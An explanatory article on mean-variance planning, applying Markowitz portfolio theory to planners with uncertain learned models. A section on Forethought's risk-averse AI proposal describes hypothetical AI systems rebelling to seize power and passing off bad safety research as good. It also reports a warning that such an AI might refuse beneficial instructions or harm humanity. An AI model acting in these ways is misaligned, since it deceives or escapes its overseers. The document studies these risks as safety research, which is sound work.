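# Mean-variance planning: using portfolio theory to make planners risk-averse when their model is uncertain

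## Planning with an uncertain model, and what portfolio theory offers

Mean-variance planning is a method for choosing a sequence of actions when their consequences are uncertain. A *planner* is a system that chooses a sequence of actions by predicting their consequences with a model. Most planners look for the plan with the highest expected return. A mean-variance planner also subtracts a penalty for spread, and scores each plan by

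E[W] − (λ/2)Var(W)

Here W is the total return of the plan, E[W] is its expected value, and Var(W) is its variance, the average squared distance of W from E[W]. The *risk-aversion coefficient* λ sets how much expected return the planner gives up to reduce variance. When λ is zero, the planner maximises only expected return.

The formula comes from finance, where Harry Markowitz proposed in 1952 that investors should weigh expected return against variance. In *Markowitz Portfolio Construction at Seventy*, Boyd, Johansson and colleagues (2024) call the resulting method the dominant quantitative one for building portfolios in practice. For the control of machines, Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, place mean-variance in a family of risk-averse methods between a risk-neutral approach, based only on the average outcome, and a worst-case approach, based only on the most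 harmful one.

Planners that use learned models have a known tendency to pick plans whose return the model overestimates. Penalizing variance, as portfolio theory does, might steer them away from such plans.

### A planner and its model

A delivery robot has to take a parcel from a depot to a customer. It can follow the street, which always takes 12 minutes. It can also cut through a park, which takes 8 minutes if the gate is open and 22 minutes if the gate is shut and the robot has to turn back. The robot earns 30 points on delivery and loses 1 point for every minute of travel.

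Such a problem is usually described as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP consists of states (where the robot is and what it has found at the gate), the actions available in each state, the transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the present state and action) and the rewards. A *trajectory* is one complete run, such as depot, shut gate, street, customer. The *return* W is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. Here it is 18 by the street, 22 through an open gate, and 8 if the gate turns out to be shut. Many applications discount later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, for some γ below 1. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as "try the gate, and take the street if it is shut".

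The gate may be open or closed, so the same policy can lead to different trajectories, and its return is random. If the gate is open with probability p, the park policy has an expected return of 22p + 8(1 − p), or 8 + 14p. This is higher than the street policy's expected return when p is above about 0.71.

The comparison is easy if p is known, but a planner usually has to learn it. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) define a world model as a learned predictor of how an environment changes in response to an agent's actions, and they find that such models are used in robotics, autonomous driving and games. According to *RENEW* (2026), these models are typically fitted by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the transition probabilities that make the recorded transitions most probable. For the gate, the maximum-likelihood estimate of p is the fraction of recorded trips on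 which the gate was open. If the robot has recorded three trips through the park, and the gate was open on all three, the estimate is 1.

In *offline reinforcement learning*, the robot learns to act from a fixed dataset and cannot run further trials in the environment to check its model. Elbaz, Novik and Salzman (2022) point out in *Wall Street Tree Search* that to outperform whoever collected the data, a planner must execute action sequences that differ from the recorded ones, and that the model becomes less accurate the more they differ.

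### Model exploitation

If the gate is actually open half the time, the park route is worth 15 on average, three points less than the street, but the fitted model predicts 22. Three open gates in a row would happen by luck one time in eight, so the mistake is not especially likely for a single shortcut.

However, a planner compares many plans. With 20 independent shortcuts of this kind, each with three recorded trips, the probability that at least one has a perfect record is about 93%. The planner will take that shortcut because it has the highest predicted return. Although none of the 20 estimates is biased, the search selects the ones that are too high.

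The term for this is *model exploitation*: choosing plans because the model overestimates them. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes it as optimisation finding the regions in which an imperfect model is "erroneously optimistic". *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition in terms of rankings. Write J_T(π) for the expected return of policy π under transition model T. Two models T and T′ are exploitable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

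J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

In the example, the street scores 18 under both models. The park scores 15 under the true model but 22 under the fitted one, so the fitted model wrongly ranks the park above the street.

Defining exploitation by how model errors change the ranking of plans distinguishes it from optimism, since a model that overestimates every plan by the same amount still leads the planner to the right one. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the predicted return of executed plans with the return received and found that every planner overestimated the return, by about 2 points when planning ten steps ahead. The study attributes this to how its value estimate was fitted, and found no evidence that its combined gradient-and-sampling planner exploited the model more than sampling alone did.

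In principle, a planner cannot entirely avoid exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that if two models order the policies differently, and neither gives all policies the same value, then any set of policies that contains an open region (roughly, one where every action probability can vary a little) includes a pair that the models rank in opposite order. This holds even among nearly optimal policies. However, the theorem shows only that such a pair exists. The reversal may be tiny, and the planner may never come near it.

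A second result in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore limits the size of the reversal. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between the two models' transition probabilities. If the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is below √(ε/δ), no pair of policies shows a reversal in which both gaps exceed ε. With δ at 0.001, the bound allows reversals of up to 0.1 at a horizon of 10 steps, where the highest possible return is 10. At a horizon of 100 steps, it allows reversals of up to 10 out of a possible 100. The bound is loose, and actual reversals may be much smaller, but it shows why small model errors matter more when a planner looks further ahead.

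Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent inside a learned model of a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs and the score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. In early runs the agent exploited the model's errors by moving in ways that kept the modelled monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness the model generates. At the lowest temperature tested, the modelled monsters never fired, and the agent scored 2,086 in the model but 193 in the real game, slightly below a random policy's 210. At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder to survive in, and the agent scored 918 there but 1,092 in the real game.

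Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often plans succeed as a planner searches for longer. Their planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples again around those, and repeats. On a task that requires moving through a door between two rooms, the share of plans that reached the goal peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout. Some of the failed plans exploited faulty position labels in the training data, so this task may be an unusually bad case. The paper tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plans failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved. In the other six, they failed on at most 8%.

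### Markowitz's portfolio problem

An investor also chooses among options whose returns can only be estimated. Markowitz (1952) began *Portfolio Selection* with the rule that an investor should maximise expected return. A portfolio's expected return is a weighted average of its assets' expected returns, so an investor who follows this rule would put all their money into the asset with the highest expected return and never have a reason to diversify. Markowitz rejected the rule because he considered diversification both sensible and common in practice.

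His alternative needs two inputs for a set of n assets. The first is a vector μ of their expected returns. The second is a covariance matrix Σ, whose entry σ_ij is the covariance of the returns of assets i and j, equal to their correlation times the product of their standard deviations. The investor chooses a vector w of weights, the fractions of the money placed in each asset, which add up to 1. The portfolio then has

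- mean w′μ, the sum of w_i μ_i over all assets;
- variance w′Σw, the sum of w_i w_j σ_ij over all pairs of assets, including each asset paired with itself.

A portfolio's mean return depends only on the mean return of each asset, but its variance also depends on how the assets move together. Holding many securities is therefore not enough to diversify a portfolio well. Markowitz gave the example of sixty railway securities, which are less well diversified than a portfolio of the same size spread over several industries, because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time.

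A portfolio is *efficient* if no other portfolio offers at least the same mean with less variance, or a higher mean with no more variance. The efficient portfolios, plotted by risk and expected return, form the *efficient frontier*. Markowitz left the choice of a point on it to the investor. One common way to make that choice is to maximise

w′μ − (λ/2)w′Σw

subject to the weights adding up to 1. Boyd and colleagues write the coefficient as γ, which equals λ/2, and note that varying it from zero to infinity traces the whole frontier.

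Two assets are enough to show the effect of correlation. Let asset A have an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 20%, and asset B an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives the best share of A:

w_A = [(μ_A − μ_B)/λ + σ_B² − σ_AB] / (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2σ_AB)

With returns written as fractions and λ = 4, the results are as follows.

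| Correlation of A and B | Best share of A | Expected return | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14% | 6.6% | 11.2% | 0.041 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 7.3% | 11.5% | 0.047 |
| 0 | 40% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 0.056 |
| −0.5 | 43% | 7.7% | 7.6% | 0.066 |

The best share of A triples across the rows, even though each asset's own properties stay the same. At zero correlation, the mix has the same standard deviation as asset B alone and earns 1.6 percentage points more, so holding only B is inefficient. *Introduction to Portfolio Theory* (Zivot, 2013) shows that when the correlation is −1, some mix of the two assets has no variance.

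Changing the coefficient λ moves the investor along the frontier. At zero correlation, the investor puts everything in A when λ = 1, 40% when λ = 4 and 28% when λ = 10. As λ grows without limit, the share in A approaches 20%, which gives the smallest variance.

The example also shows that Markowitz's formula does not protect against errors in its own inputs. When assets are close substitutes, a small error in the inputs produces a large change in the portfolio. If the estimate of A's expected return rises from 10% to 11%, the best share of A goes from 40% to 45% at zero correlation, but from 14% to 32% at a correlation of 0.9. Boyd and colleagues report that some critics call the method "estimation-error maximization" because the optimiser favours assets whose estimates happen to be too good. This is much the same failure as model exploitation. Boyd and colleagues accept the criticism for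 naive uses of the method, and answer it with further constraints and penalties that keep the optimiser from relying fully on its data.

### From assets to plans

The proposed approach treats plans as assets and their returns as asset returns, with λ setting the degree of caution. In the simplest version, the planner scores each plan separately by E[W] − (λ/2)Var(W) and executes the one with the highest score. Elbaz and colleagues apply the idea in their planner, Wall Street Tree Search, which treats candidate trajectories as assets and divides search effort among them instead of money.

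For the delivery robot, the variance has to reflect how little three trips reveal about the gate. If the planner treats the estimate p = 1 as exact, the park route has a return of 22 and a variance of zero, and no value of λ will change the decision. One simple approach is to treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the first trip. After three open gates, Bayes' rule then gives a probability of 0.8 that the gate will be open next time. The expected return of the park route drops to 19.2, and its variance, which now includes both chance and uncertainty about p, is 14² × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 31.4. The street still has a return of 18 with no variance, so a planner with λ above about 0.077 will take it.

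This caution also makes the planner reject good shortcuts. A shortcut whose gate is open 95% of the time is worth 21.3, well above the street, but after the gate has been open three times, its record is identical to that of the bad shortcut, so the cautious planner will reject both.

No single value of λ suits every task, either. In Ha and Schmidhuber's experiment, the agent trained at a temperature of 1.15 averaged 1,092 in the real game with a standard deviation of 556, while the agent trained at 1.30 averaged 753 with a standard deviation of 139. The mean-variance objective ranks the steadier agent higher once λ exceeds about 0.0023. This threshold is far smaller than the robot's, mainly because the game's scores are in larger units. If all rewards are multiplied by ten, λ must be divided by ten to keep the same choices.

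Markowitz set two conditions for using his rule in practice. The investor must want to act on mean and variance, and must be able to find reasonable values for them. It is unclear whether either condition holds in planning, and planning also raises the question of whether a plan behaves like a portfolio.

Expected return alone doesn't show how much outcomes vary. Petrik (2023), in *Safe RL*, shows three pest-control policies for a farm that all have an expected profit of $1,000 a season but very different spreads around it. But Petrik also notes that variance penalises unusually good outcomes along with bad ones, and its use can be justified by expected utility only under particular conditions.

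A plan differs from a portfolio in two ways. An investor can hold 40% of one asset and 60% of another, but the robot has one parcel and must send it one way or the other. The robot also learns something when it reaches the gate and can then change course, whereas Markowitz's investor chooses once and waits.

The planner may not be able to estimate the variance well. Levine and colleagues (2020) warn in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that well-calibrated uncertainty estimates are often very hard to get from deep neural networks, and that the estimates must be more accurate for acting cautiously than for exploring. Tian and colleagues' experiments illustrate the problem with a related signal, the distance between a plan's predicted final state and the nearest training example. They used this distance to try to tell failing plans from successful ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation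 and 0.5 is a random guess, it scored 0.47 on the door task and 0.46 on a robot arm task. The predicted final states of failing plans looked like ordinary data because the search had optimised them to look like the goal.

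## When variance is a sound measure of risk

Markowitz meant his rule for investors who want to choose by mean and variance. The usual argument for choosing this way comes from *expected utility theory*, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. The theory gives each outcome W a *utility* u(W), a number for how much the decision-maker values it, and ranks options by their average utility, E[u(W)].

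Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility*, stress that this ranking rule is a theorem, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived from axioms about preferences between gambles. One axiom, *transitivity*, requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Another, *independence*, requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer a gamble between A and C to one between B and C at the same odds.

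In expected utility theory, people avoid risk because each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before. Losing 10 lowers their utility by more than winning 10 raises it, so they turn down an even bet. Variance does not appear in the theory's axioms, so by this standard the mean-variance objective is sound if it ranks options as some reasonable utility function would.

### Two exact cases

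Take the quadratic utility function u(W) = 2aW − W², and write μ and σ² for the mean and variance of W. Because E[W²] = μ² + σ²,

E[u(W)] = 2aμ − μ² − σ².

If utility is quadratic in wealth W, expected utility depends only on the mean μ and variance of W, whatever the shape of the distribution. Johnstone and Lindley note that no other kind of utility function has this property. Expected utility contains a μ² term that the mean-variance objective lacks. But as long as μ is below a, the wealth at which utility peaks, expected utility rises with the mean and falls with the variance, so the best portfolio lies on the efficient frontier. If that portfolio has mean μ*, an investor who maximises E[W] − (λ/2)Var(W) with λ = 1/(a − μ*) will choose it too.

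Quadratic utility describes most people's values poorly. It peaks at W = a, so beyond that point more money makes the investor worse off. Below the peak, the investor becomes more averse to a bet of a given size as they get richer.

Exponential utility, u(W) = −e^(−λW), always rises with W. If W is normally distributed, the expected value of e^(−λW) is the integral of e^(−λw) times the normal density. The exponent inside the integral is −λw − (w − μ)²/(2σ²), and completing the square turns it into

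−(w − μ + λσ²)²/(2σ²) − λμ + λ²σ²/2.

The first term is the exponent of a normal density with mean μ − λσ², and that density integrates to 1. The other two terms do not depend on w, so they come outside the integral:

E[u(W)] = −exp[−λ(μ − (λ/2)σ²)].

This expected utility rises whenever μ − (λ/2)σ² rises, so both rank gambles in the same order, with the same λ. The derivation also explains the factor of one half. μ − (λ/2)σ² is the *certainty equivalent* of the gamble, the sure return that the investor likes as much as the gamble itself.

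A return that adds up many small, independent rewards is close to normal, but the delivery robot's return is not, because the park route gives either 22 or 8. If the gate is open with probability 0.8, a robot with exponential utility switches to the street once λ exceeds about 0.065, while the mean-variance robot switches at 0.077. Between those values, the mean-variance robot takes a risk that exponential utility would rule out. It makes this error because the unlikely outcome lies far below the mean, and variance would be the same if that outcome were equally far above it.

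### Approximation for smaller risks

Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt showed that the variance penalty approximates any smooth utility function when the risk is small. Expanding u around the mean and averaging gives

E[u(W)] ≈ u(μ) + ½u″(μ)σ².

Let π be the amount of expected return that the investor would give up to be rid of the risk. The utility of the sure amount μ − π is roughly u(μ) − πu′(μ). Setting the two expressions equal gives

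π ≈ ½Aσ², where A = −u″(μ)/u′(μ).

The certainty equivalent is therefore about μ − (A/2)σ², which is the mean-variance objective with λ = A. Johnstone and Lindley call A the Pratt–Arrow measure of absolute risk aversion. The same expansion, with an extra term, applies to a decision-maker who thinks several models are possible.

The example of an investor with logarithmic utility and a wealth of 100 shows how the approximation becomes less accurate. For this investor, A is 1 divided by wealth, or 0.01.

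| Even chance of winning or losing | Exact certainty equivalent | Mean-variance estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| 50 | 86.6 | 87.5 |
| 90 | 43.6 | 59.5 |

The right λ also changes with wealth. At a wealth of 1,000, it is 0.001. A planner with a fixed λ matches this investor only near one level of return.

How small a risk has to be for variance to measure it well is partly an empirical question. Markowitz (2012), in *Topics in Applied Investment Management*, describes a test that he and Haim Levy published in 1979. They took historical returns on investment companies and stocks, computed the average utility of each under several utility functions, and compared it with an estimate based only on mean and variance. The table gives some of the correlations between the two.

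| Utility function | Returns | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 149 investment companies, annual | 0.997 |
| Logarithmic | 97 single stocks, annual | 0.880 |
| Logarithmic | 97 single stocks, monthly | 0.995 |
| Logarithmic | 19 portfolios of five or six stocks, annual | 0.998 |
| Exponential, coefficient 3 | 149 investment companies, annual | 0.949 |
| Exponential, coefficient 5 | 149 investment companies, annual | 0.855 |
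| Exponential, coefficient 10 | 149 investment companies, annual | 0.447 |

The approximation did well for diversified portfolios and short holding periods, and badly for very risk-averse investors. Some of the error at a risk-aversion coefficient of 10 may come from how the approximation uses the variance. If returns were normal with a standard deviation of 20%, risk would multiply the investor's expected disutility by e², or about 7.4, but the second-order expansion gives 3.

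Markowitz argues in defence that few investors have such preferences. Someone with a risk-aversion coefficient of 10 would choose a sure 10% return over an even chance of no gain or a blank cheque. He and Levy called this pathological risk aversion.

Later tests mostly supported the approximation. *Mean-variance versus direct utility maximization* (1984) extended the comparison from a fixed list of return distributions to every portfolio an investor could form under the standard constraints. Markowitz also cites a study in which the approximation worked for portfolios of ten call options, whose returns are far from normally distributed. Another study he cites found that it could do poorly for highly leveraged portfolios.

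Markowitz (2014), in *Mean–variance approximations to expected utility*, rejects the common claim that his method requires normal returns or quadratic utility, though either would be sufficient. He argues that it only requires a careful choice from the efficient frontier to come close to maximising expected utility for a wide variety of risk-averse utility functions. Whelan (2026), in *A Simple Expected-Utility Foundation for Mean-Variance Portfolio Choice*, reaches a similar portfolio by expanding utility around the wealth an investor would have without taking any risk. Adding the third-order term, which accounts for lopsided returns, left the mix of assets almost unchanged.

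This evidence comes from financial markets and carries over to planning only in part. A robot that executes one plan resembles the holder of a single stock more than the holder of a fund, and the single-stock correlation was the lowest of the four for logarithmic utility. A plan may also have only two outcomes, success or a crash, whereas even a single stock's returns are spread over a range.

### Rejecting a free lottery ticket

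One plan *dominates* another if it returns at least as much in every outcome and more in some. A mean-variance planner can choose the dominated plan, which is a mistake for anyone who prefers a higher return to a lower one, however much they dislike risk.

Suppose someone offers the planner a free lottery ticket with a 1% chance of paying 100. The ticket cannot lose money, so accepting it dominates refusing it. Its mean is 1 and its variance is 0.01 × 100² − 1², or 99. At λ = 0.1, the ticket scores

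1 − 0.05 × 99 = −3.95.

Refusing scores 0, so the planner refuses. A planner with exponential utility and the same λ would value the ticket at about 0.10, which is a tenth of its expected value but still more than 0. The refusal therefore comes from using variance in place of utility, not from how risk-averse the planner is.

The Norwegian insurance theorist Karl Borch made the best-known version of this objection in 1969. Johnstone and Lindley illustrate it with two tickets, each with an even chance of winning. Ticket A pays 25 or −5, and ticket B pays 45 or −5. B dominates A, but a mean-variance investor with λ = 0.05 is indifferent between them, because A has mean 10 and variance 225 while B has mean 20 and variance 625. With any higher λ, the investor prefers A.

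Borch showed that the example is easy to reproduce. Take any two pairs of means and standard deviations, (μ₁, σ₁) and (μ₂, σ₂), in which both the means and the standard deviations differ. He constructed two assets with exactly these values that share the same payoff x with probability 1 − p and otherwise pay y₁ and y₂, where

- x = (σ₁μ₂ − σ₂μ₁)/(σ₁ − σ₂)
- p = (μ₁ − μ₂)²/[(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²]
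- y₁ = μ₁ + σ₁(σ₁ − σ₂)/(μ₁ − μ₂)
- y₂ = μ₂ + σ₂(σ₁ − σ₂)/(μ₁ − μ₂)

Since y₁ and y₂ differ, one asset dominates the other, and nobody should be indifferent between them. Borch concluded that an investor cannot have indifference curves over mean and variance. Johnstone and Lindley think Borch proved only that nobody can sensibly be indifferent between *every* pair of assets with the given means and variances.

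They also report a 1977 rebuttal by David Baron, which starts from the point that ranking all gambles by mean and variance implies quadratic utility. An investor with quadratic utility who is indifferent between tickets A and B must have a = 35. That investor's utility peaks at 35 and is the same at 25 as at 45, so the larger prize is no better for them. The indifference is therefore consistent, but few people or robot designers have values like that.

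Majumdar and Pavone's *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* gives an example in which two controllers face four equally likely disturbances. The first incurs costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second incurs 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first controller's cost is never higher, but its expected cost plus variance is 3.75, against 3.4375 for the second, so a robot that minimises this sum picks the worse controller. In terms of returns, the sum corresponds to λ = 2, and the robot makes the same mistake at any λ above about 0.89.

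A simple calculation shows when this can happen. Raising the payoff of an outcome that has probability p changes the score at a rate of

p[1 − λ(W − μ)],

where W is the payoff in that outcome. The rate is negative once W exceeds the mean by more than 1/λ. It follows that a dominating plan can lose to the plan it dominates only if one of its own outcomes is more than 1/λ above its mean. At λ = 0.1 the limit is 10, and the lottery prize is 99 above the mean. The delivery robot is safe: at λ = 0.077 the limit is 13, and the best outcome in the park is only 2.8 above the mean.

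Variance suits Ha and Schmidhuber's game-playing agents less well as a measure of risk. At λ = 0.0023, where the objective starts to rank the steadier agent higher, the limit is about 430 time steps above the mean. The other agent averaged 1,092 steps in episodes of up to 2,100, so lengthening one of its longest episodes would lower its score.

The problem is therefore worst for returns with a long upper tail, such as those of a research project that usually finds nothing and occasionally finds something valuable. When returns have a long lower tail, a mean-variance planner can instead underestimate the risk. For example, a plan with a 99% chance of 2 and a 1% chance of −98 has the same mean and variance as the free lottery ticket, so it also scores −3.95 at λ = 0.1, but its certainty equivalent with exponential utility is about −52.

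Defenders of mean-variance can reply that the formula was never meant for such gambles. Aivazian, Callen and Krinsky, in *Mean-Variance Utility Functions and the Demand for Risky Assets*, credit Levy and Markowitz with reviving mean-variance analysis after Borch's criticism by testing it on returns that investors actually face. Investors can also usually take a small share of a gamble. At λ = 0.1, a tenth of the lottery ticket scores about +0.05, so an investor who could take that share would do so. Markowitz also asks investors to choose *carefully* from the frontier. Accepting the ticket has a higher mean and refusing it has a lower variance, so both choices are efficient, and an investor who compared them would see which was better.

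These replies are convincing for portfolios, but much less so for planners. A robot usually cannot execute a tenth of a plan, and a program that maximises a fixed formula does not otherwise examine the options. According to *Modifying the Mean-Variance Approach to Avoid Violations of Stochastic Dominance*, data on human choices do not commonly show the dominance violations that the mean-variance approach implies. Some other measures of risk respect dominance by construction.

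### What the return measures

The expected-utility argument for penalizing variance assumes that W is something like money, where each additional unit is worth less than the last. A planner's return measures whatever the reward designer chose, so it may not have this property.

Suppose the delivery robot's points measure value, so that each minute of delay is as bad as any other. Under expected utility theory, the robot should then maximise expected points, so it should cut through the park, which has 19.2 expected points to the street's 18. The theory rules out a positive λ, because the points should already include whatever makes some outcomes especially bad.

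Suppose instead that customers hardly notice a 12-minute delivery but cancel their accounts after a 22-minute one. The points then understate how bad the shut gate is, so it makes sense for the planner to be risk-averse in points. The designer could correct the rewards, apply a concave utility function to the total, or approximate that function with a variance penalty.

Majumdar and Pavone warn that correcting the rewards, by adjusting a robot's costs until it behaves cautiously, can turn into "cost function hacking" and lead to irrational behaviour. Their theory instead assumes that all costs are in money, as an investor's are. This gives a measure of risk a definite meaning, as the deposit that a regulator would demand before letting the robot operate.

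A reward is often only a proxy for value, but this supports a variance penalty only for some kinds of proxy. The penalty helps when the reward counts something with diminishing value, such as parcels delivered or money earned, but not when the reward leaves something out. For example, if the robot's points ignore damage to flower beds, a route that crosses a flower bed on every trip may have no variance, so the penalty would not discourage it.

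Expected utility theory also doesn't call for a penalty just because the planner is unsure of its model. The park's expected return of 19.2 already accounts for how little the robot can learn about the gate from three trips. If the robot's starting probabilities are reasonable, that figure needs no further correction. Anyone arguing for more caution has to show that the planner's probabilities are still too optimistic, as they are when a planner picks the best of many maximum-likelihood estimates.

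### Risk aversion about value itself

Some philosophers reject the claim that a rational agent must be neutral about risks to value. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, introduces the idea with two diners, Nate and Kate. Both value dinner at restaurant A more than twice as much as dinner at restaurant B. They think they have a 50% chance of a table at A and are sure of one at B. Nate tries A, and Kate goes to B. If the utilities are right, expected utility theory implies that Kate has made a mistake, but her choice does not look irrational.

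Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* theory allows both choices. For an option that gives a utility of H with probability p and a lower utility L otherwise, the theory assigns the value

L + r(p)(H − L).

The function r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a half chance of doing better than the worst outcome counts for only a quarter. Suppose a table at A is worth 2.5 to Kate, a table at B is worth 1, and no dinner is worth 0. With r(p) = p², a half chance of a table at A is worth 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.625, so she goes to B. On Buchak's account, Nate and Kate want the same things but have different strategies for getting them.

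An opponent can answer that Kate's utilities must be incomplete. If she would spend the evening worrying about a table, the worry is part of the outcome and belongs in its utility. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that this view makes a person's attitude to risk something that person values for its own sake. Expected utility theory can then accommodate Kate, but only by changing what the utilities measure.

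Buchak's theory supports aversion to risk in value but not the mean-variance formula. With the risk function r(p) = p², the robot values the park at 8 + 0.64 × 14, or about 17, and takes the street. But it values the free lottery ticket at 0.01 and accepts it. As long as r rises with p, a robot that follows the theory never chooses a dominated option.

People's choices do not support the mean-variance objective either. In Maurice Allais's test, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No assignment of utilities to amounts of money fits both choices, because together they violate the independence axiom. The mean-variance objective also violates independence, but no value of λ fits both choices, because with returns in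 millions the first requires λ to be above 0.53 and the second requires it to be below 0.37.

Whether an AI system should be averse to risk in value also depends on whom it acts for. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite experiments in which 56% to 81% of participants were risk-averse in choices between lotteries, some with prizes below $4. Diminishing value can hardly explain caution over such small sums. They contrast two kinds of AI agent. A *proxy agent* represents its user in tasks such as sending emails and arranging meetings, and should copy the user's attitude to risk. An *off-the-shelf tool* exists to get good results, and its developers may set its attitude to risk or let users choose from a menu. They compare such a menu to a choice of retirement funds. In one hypothetical record for 1970 to 2014, a conservative portfolio turned $10,000 into about $390,000 and never lost more than 14%,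 while an aggressive one reached about $892,000 but lost 44% at its worst.

Developers often do not know what a user would choose. In such cases, Buchak advises assuming the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable. For example, a carpool driver needs the passengers' permission to drive with broken seat belts, but not to arrive late after fixing them. Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that caution is always the safer default, because a user who misses a likely gain also loses something. For a mean-variance planner, this means a high λ needs as much justification as a low one.

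### AI systems that are risk-averse in resources

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) applies the distinction between resources and value to AI safety. It proposes training AI systems to value each extra unit of money, computing power or other resources less than the last. An AI with harmful goals might then prefer a reliable salary to a risky attempt to seize power.

The proposal uses exponential utility, u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α plays the part of λ. The coefficient is the same at every level of wealth, so economists call this *constant absolute risk aversion*. In the main example, α is 0.01. The AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the universe, and that humans have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay it. The AI cooperates if

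0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which holds for a payment x of about $394. This is a one-off value; spread over time at a discount rate of 10% a year, it comes to about 10 cents a day. With α at 0.000001, the AI is nearly neutral about bets of $1,000, and the payment rises to $3.94 million. An α that is too high causes a different problem, because the AI would rather steal $10 with near certainty than earn more with less certainty.

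Levy and Markowitz dismissed preferences like these as pathological in an investor, but Forethought gives several reasons for wanting an AI to have them. Exponential utility has an upper limit, so no prize can outweigh a sufficiently reliable salary. The AI's choices do not depend on its existing wealth, so it does not take bigger risks as it gets richer, and trainers can judge its choices without knowing how rich it thinks it is. Unlike Buchak's theory, exponential utility also satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and so avoids the usual *money pumps*, which are series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave the agent worse off.

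A variance penalty would be a poor substitute for exponential utility. With λ at 0.01, a mean-variance agent would reject a coin flip that pays either nothing or a prize above $400. An agent with exponential utility and the same λ would never value that gamble below zero, and its valuation would approach about $69 as the prize grew.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* distinguishes caution about money from risk-averse reinforcement learning, which makes a system averse to variation in its return, the score that training uses to update it. One of its proposed training methods pays the AI so that its expected utility from money rises linearly with its expected return. Training can then maximise expected return, with no variance penalty, and still teach the AI to be cautious about money.

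The proposal is less suitable for an AI that cares directly about human welfare. If resources convert into welfare at a steady rate, an AI that is averse to risk in one will be averse to risk in the other. Forethought warns that such an AI might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good, because of a tiny added chance of a terrible future, or even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out something worse. Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine constant absolute risk aversion with unconstrained welfare maximisation.

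It is uncertain whether the training would work, because developers can train only on small gambles, while the gamble that matters is enormous. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026) tested this by training Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to choose cautiously at low stakes, then raising the stakes to astronomical levels. Forethought reports that the caution carried over substantially, though imperfectly.

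Critics object that such AIs would be less useful. One concern is that an AI that runs a large company has to take some risks with resources. Forethought replies that the AI would be cautious only about its own wealth. Hedge funds already use bonuses to make cautious traders take more risk with the fund's money. Another concern is that an AI that works for pay has a reason to do safety research only as well as its overseers can measure. Forethought suggests paying later, once people can judge the work. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a five-year delay would raise the $394 payment to about $633. But this works only if people can eventually tell good research from bad, and if the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid for good work than to succeed by rebelling or by passing off bad work as good.

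## Variance from chance and variance from not knowing the model

The calculations so far have used a single figure for the variance of a plan, but a plan's return can vary for two reasons. The gate in the park may be shut on the day, and the robot may be wrong about how often it is shut. More recorded trips would improve the robot's estimate, but whether the gate is shut on a given day would still depend on chance.

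Let Θ stand for the true model, which the planner does not know. Under any one model, the return has a mean E[W|Θ] and a variance Var(W|Θ). The *law of total variance* relates these to the overall variance:

Var(W) = E[Var(W|Θ)] + Var(E[W|Θ]).

To derive it, write m for E[W|Θ] and v for Var(W|Θ). Within one model, the expected value of W² is v + m². Averaging over models gives E[W²] = E[v] + E[m²], and the overall mean is E[W] = E[m]. Therefore

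Var(W) = E[W²] − E[W]² = E[v] + E[m²] − E[m]²,

and E[m²] − E[m]² is the variance of m.

The term E[Var(W|Θ)] is the *variance from chance*, often called aleatoric. It is the variance that would remain, on average, if the planner learned the true model. The term Var(E[W|Θ]) is the *variance from model uncertainty*, often called epistemic. It measures how much the expected return differs between the planner's candidate models.

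After three trips, all with the gate open, the park route had a variance of about 31.4, of which 26.1 came from chance and 5.2 from model uncertainty. With 300 recorded trips and the gate open on 240 of them, the total would be almost the same, at 31.6, but only 0.1 would come from model uncertainty.

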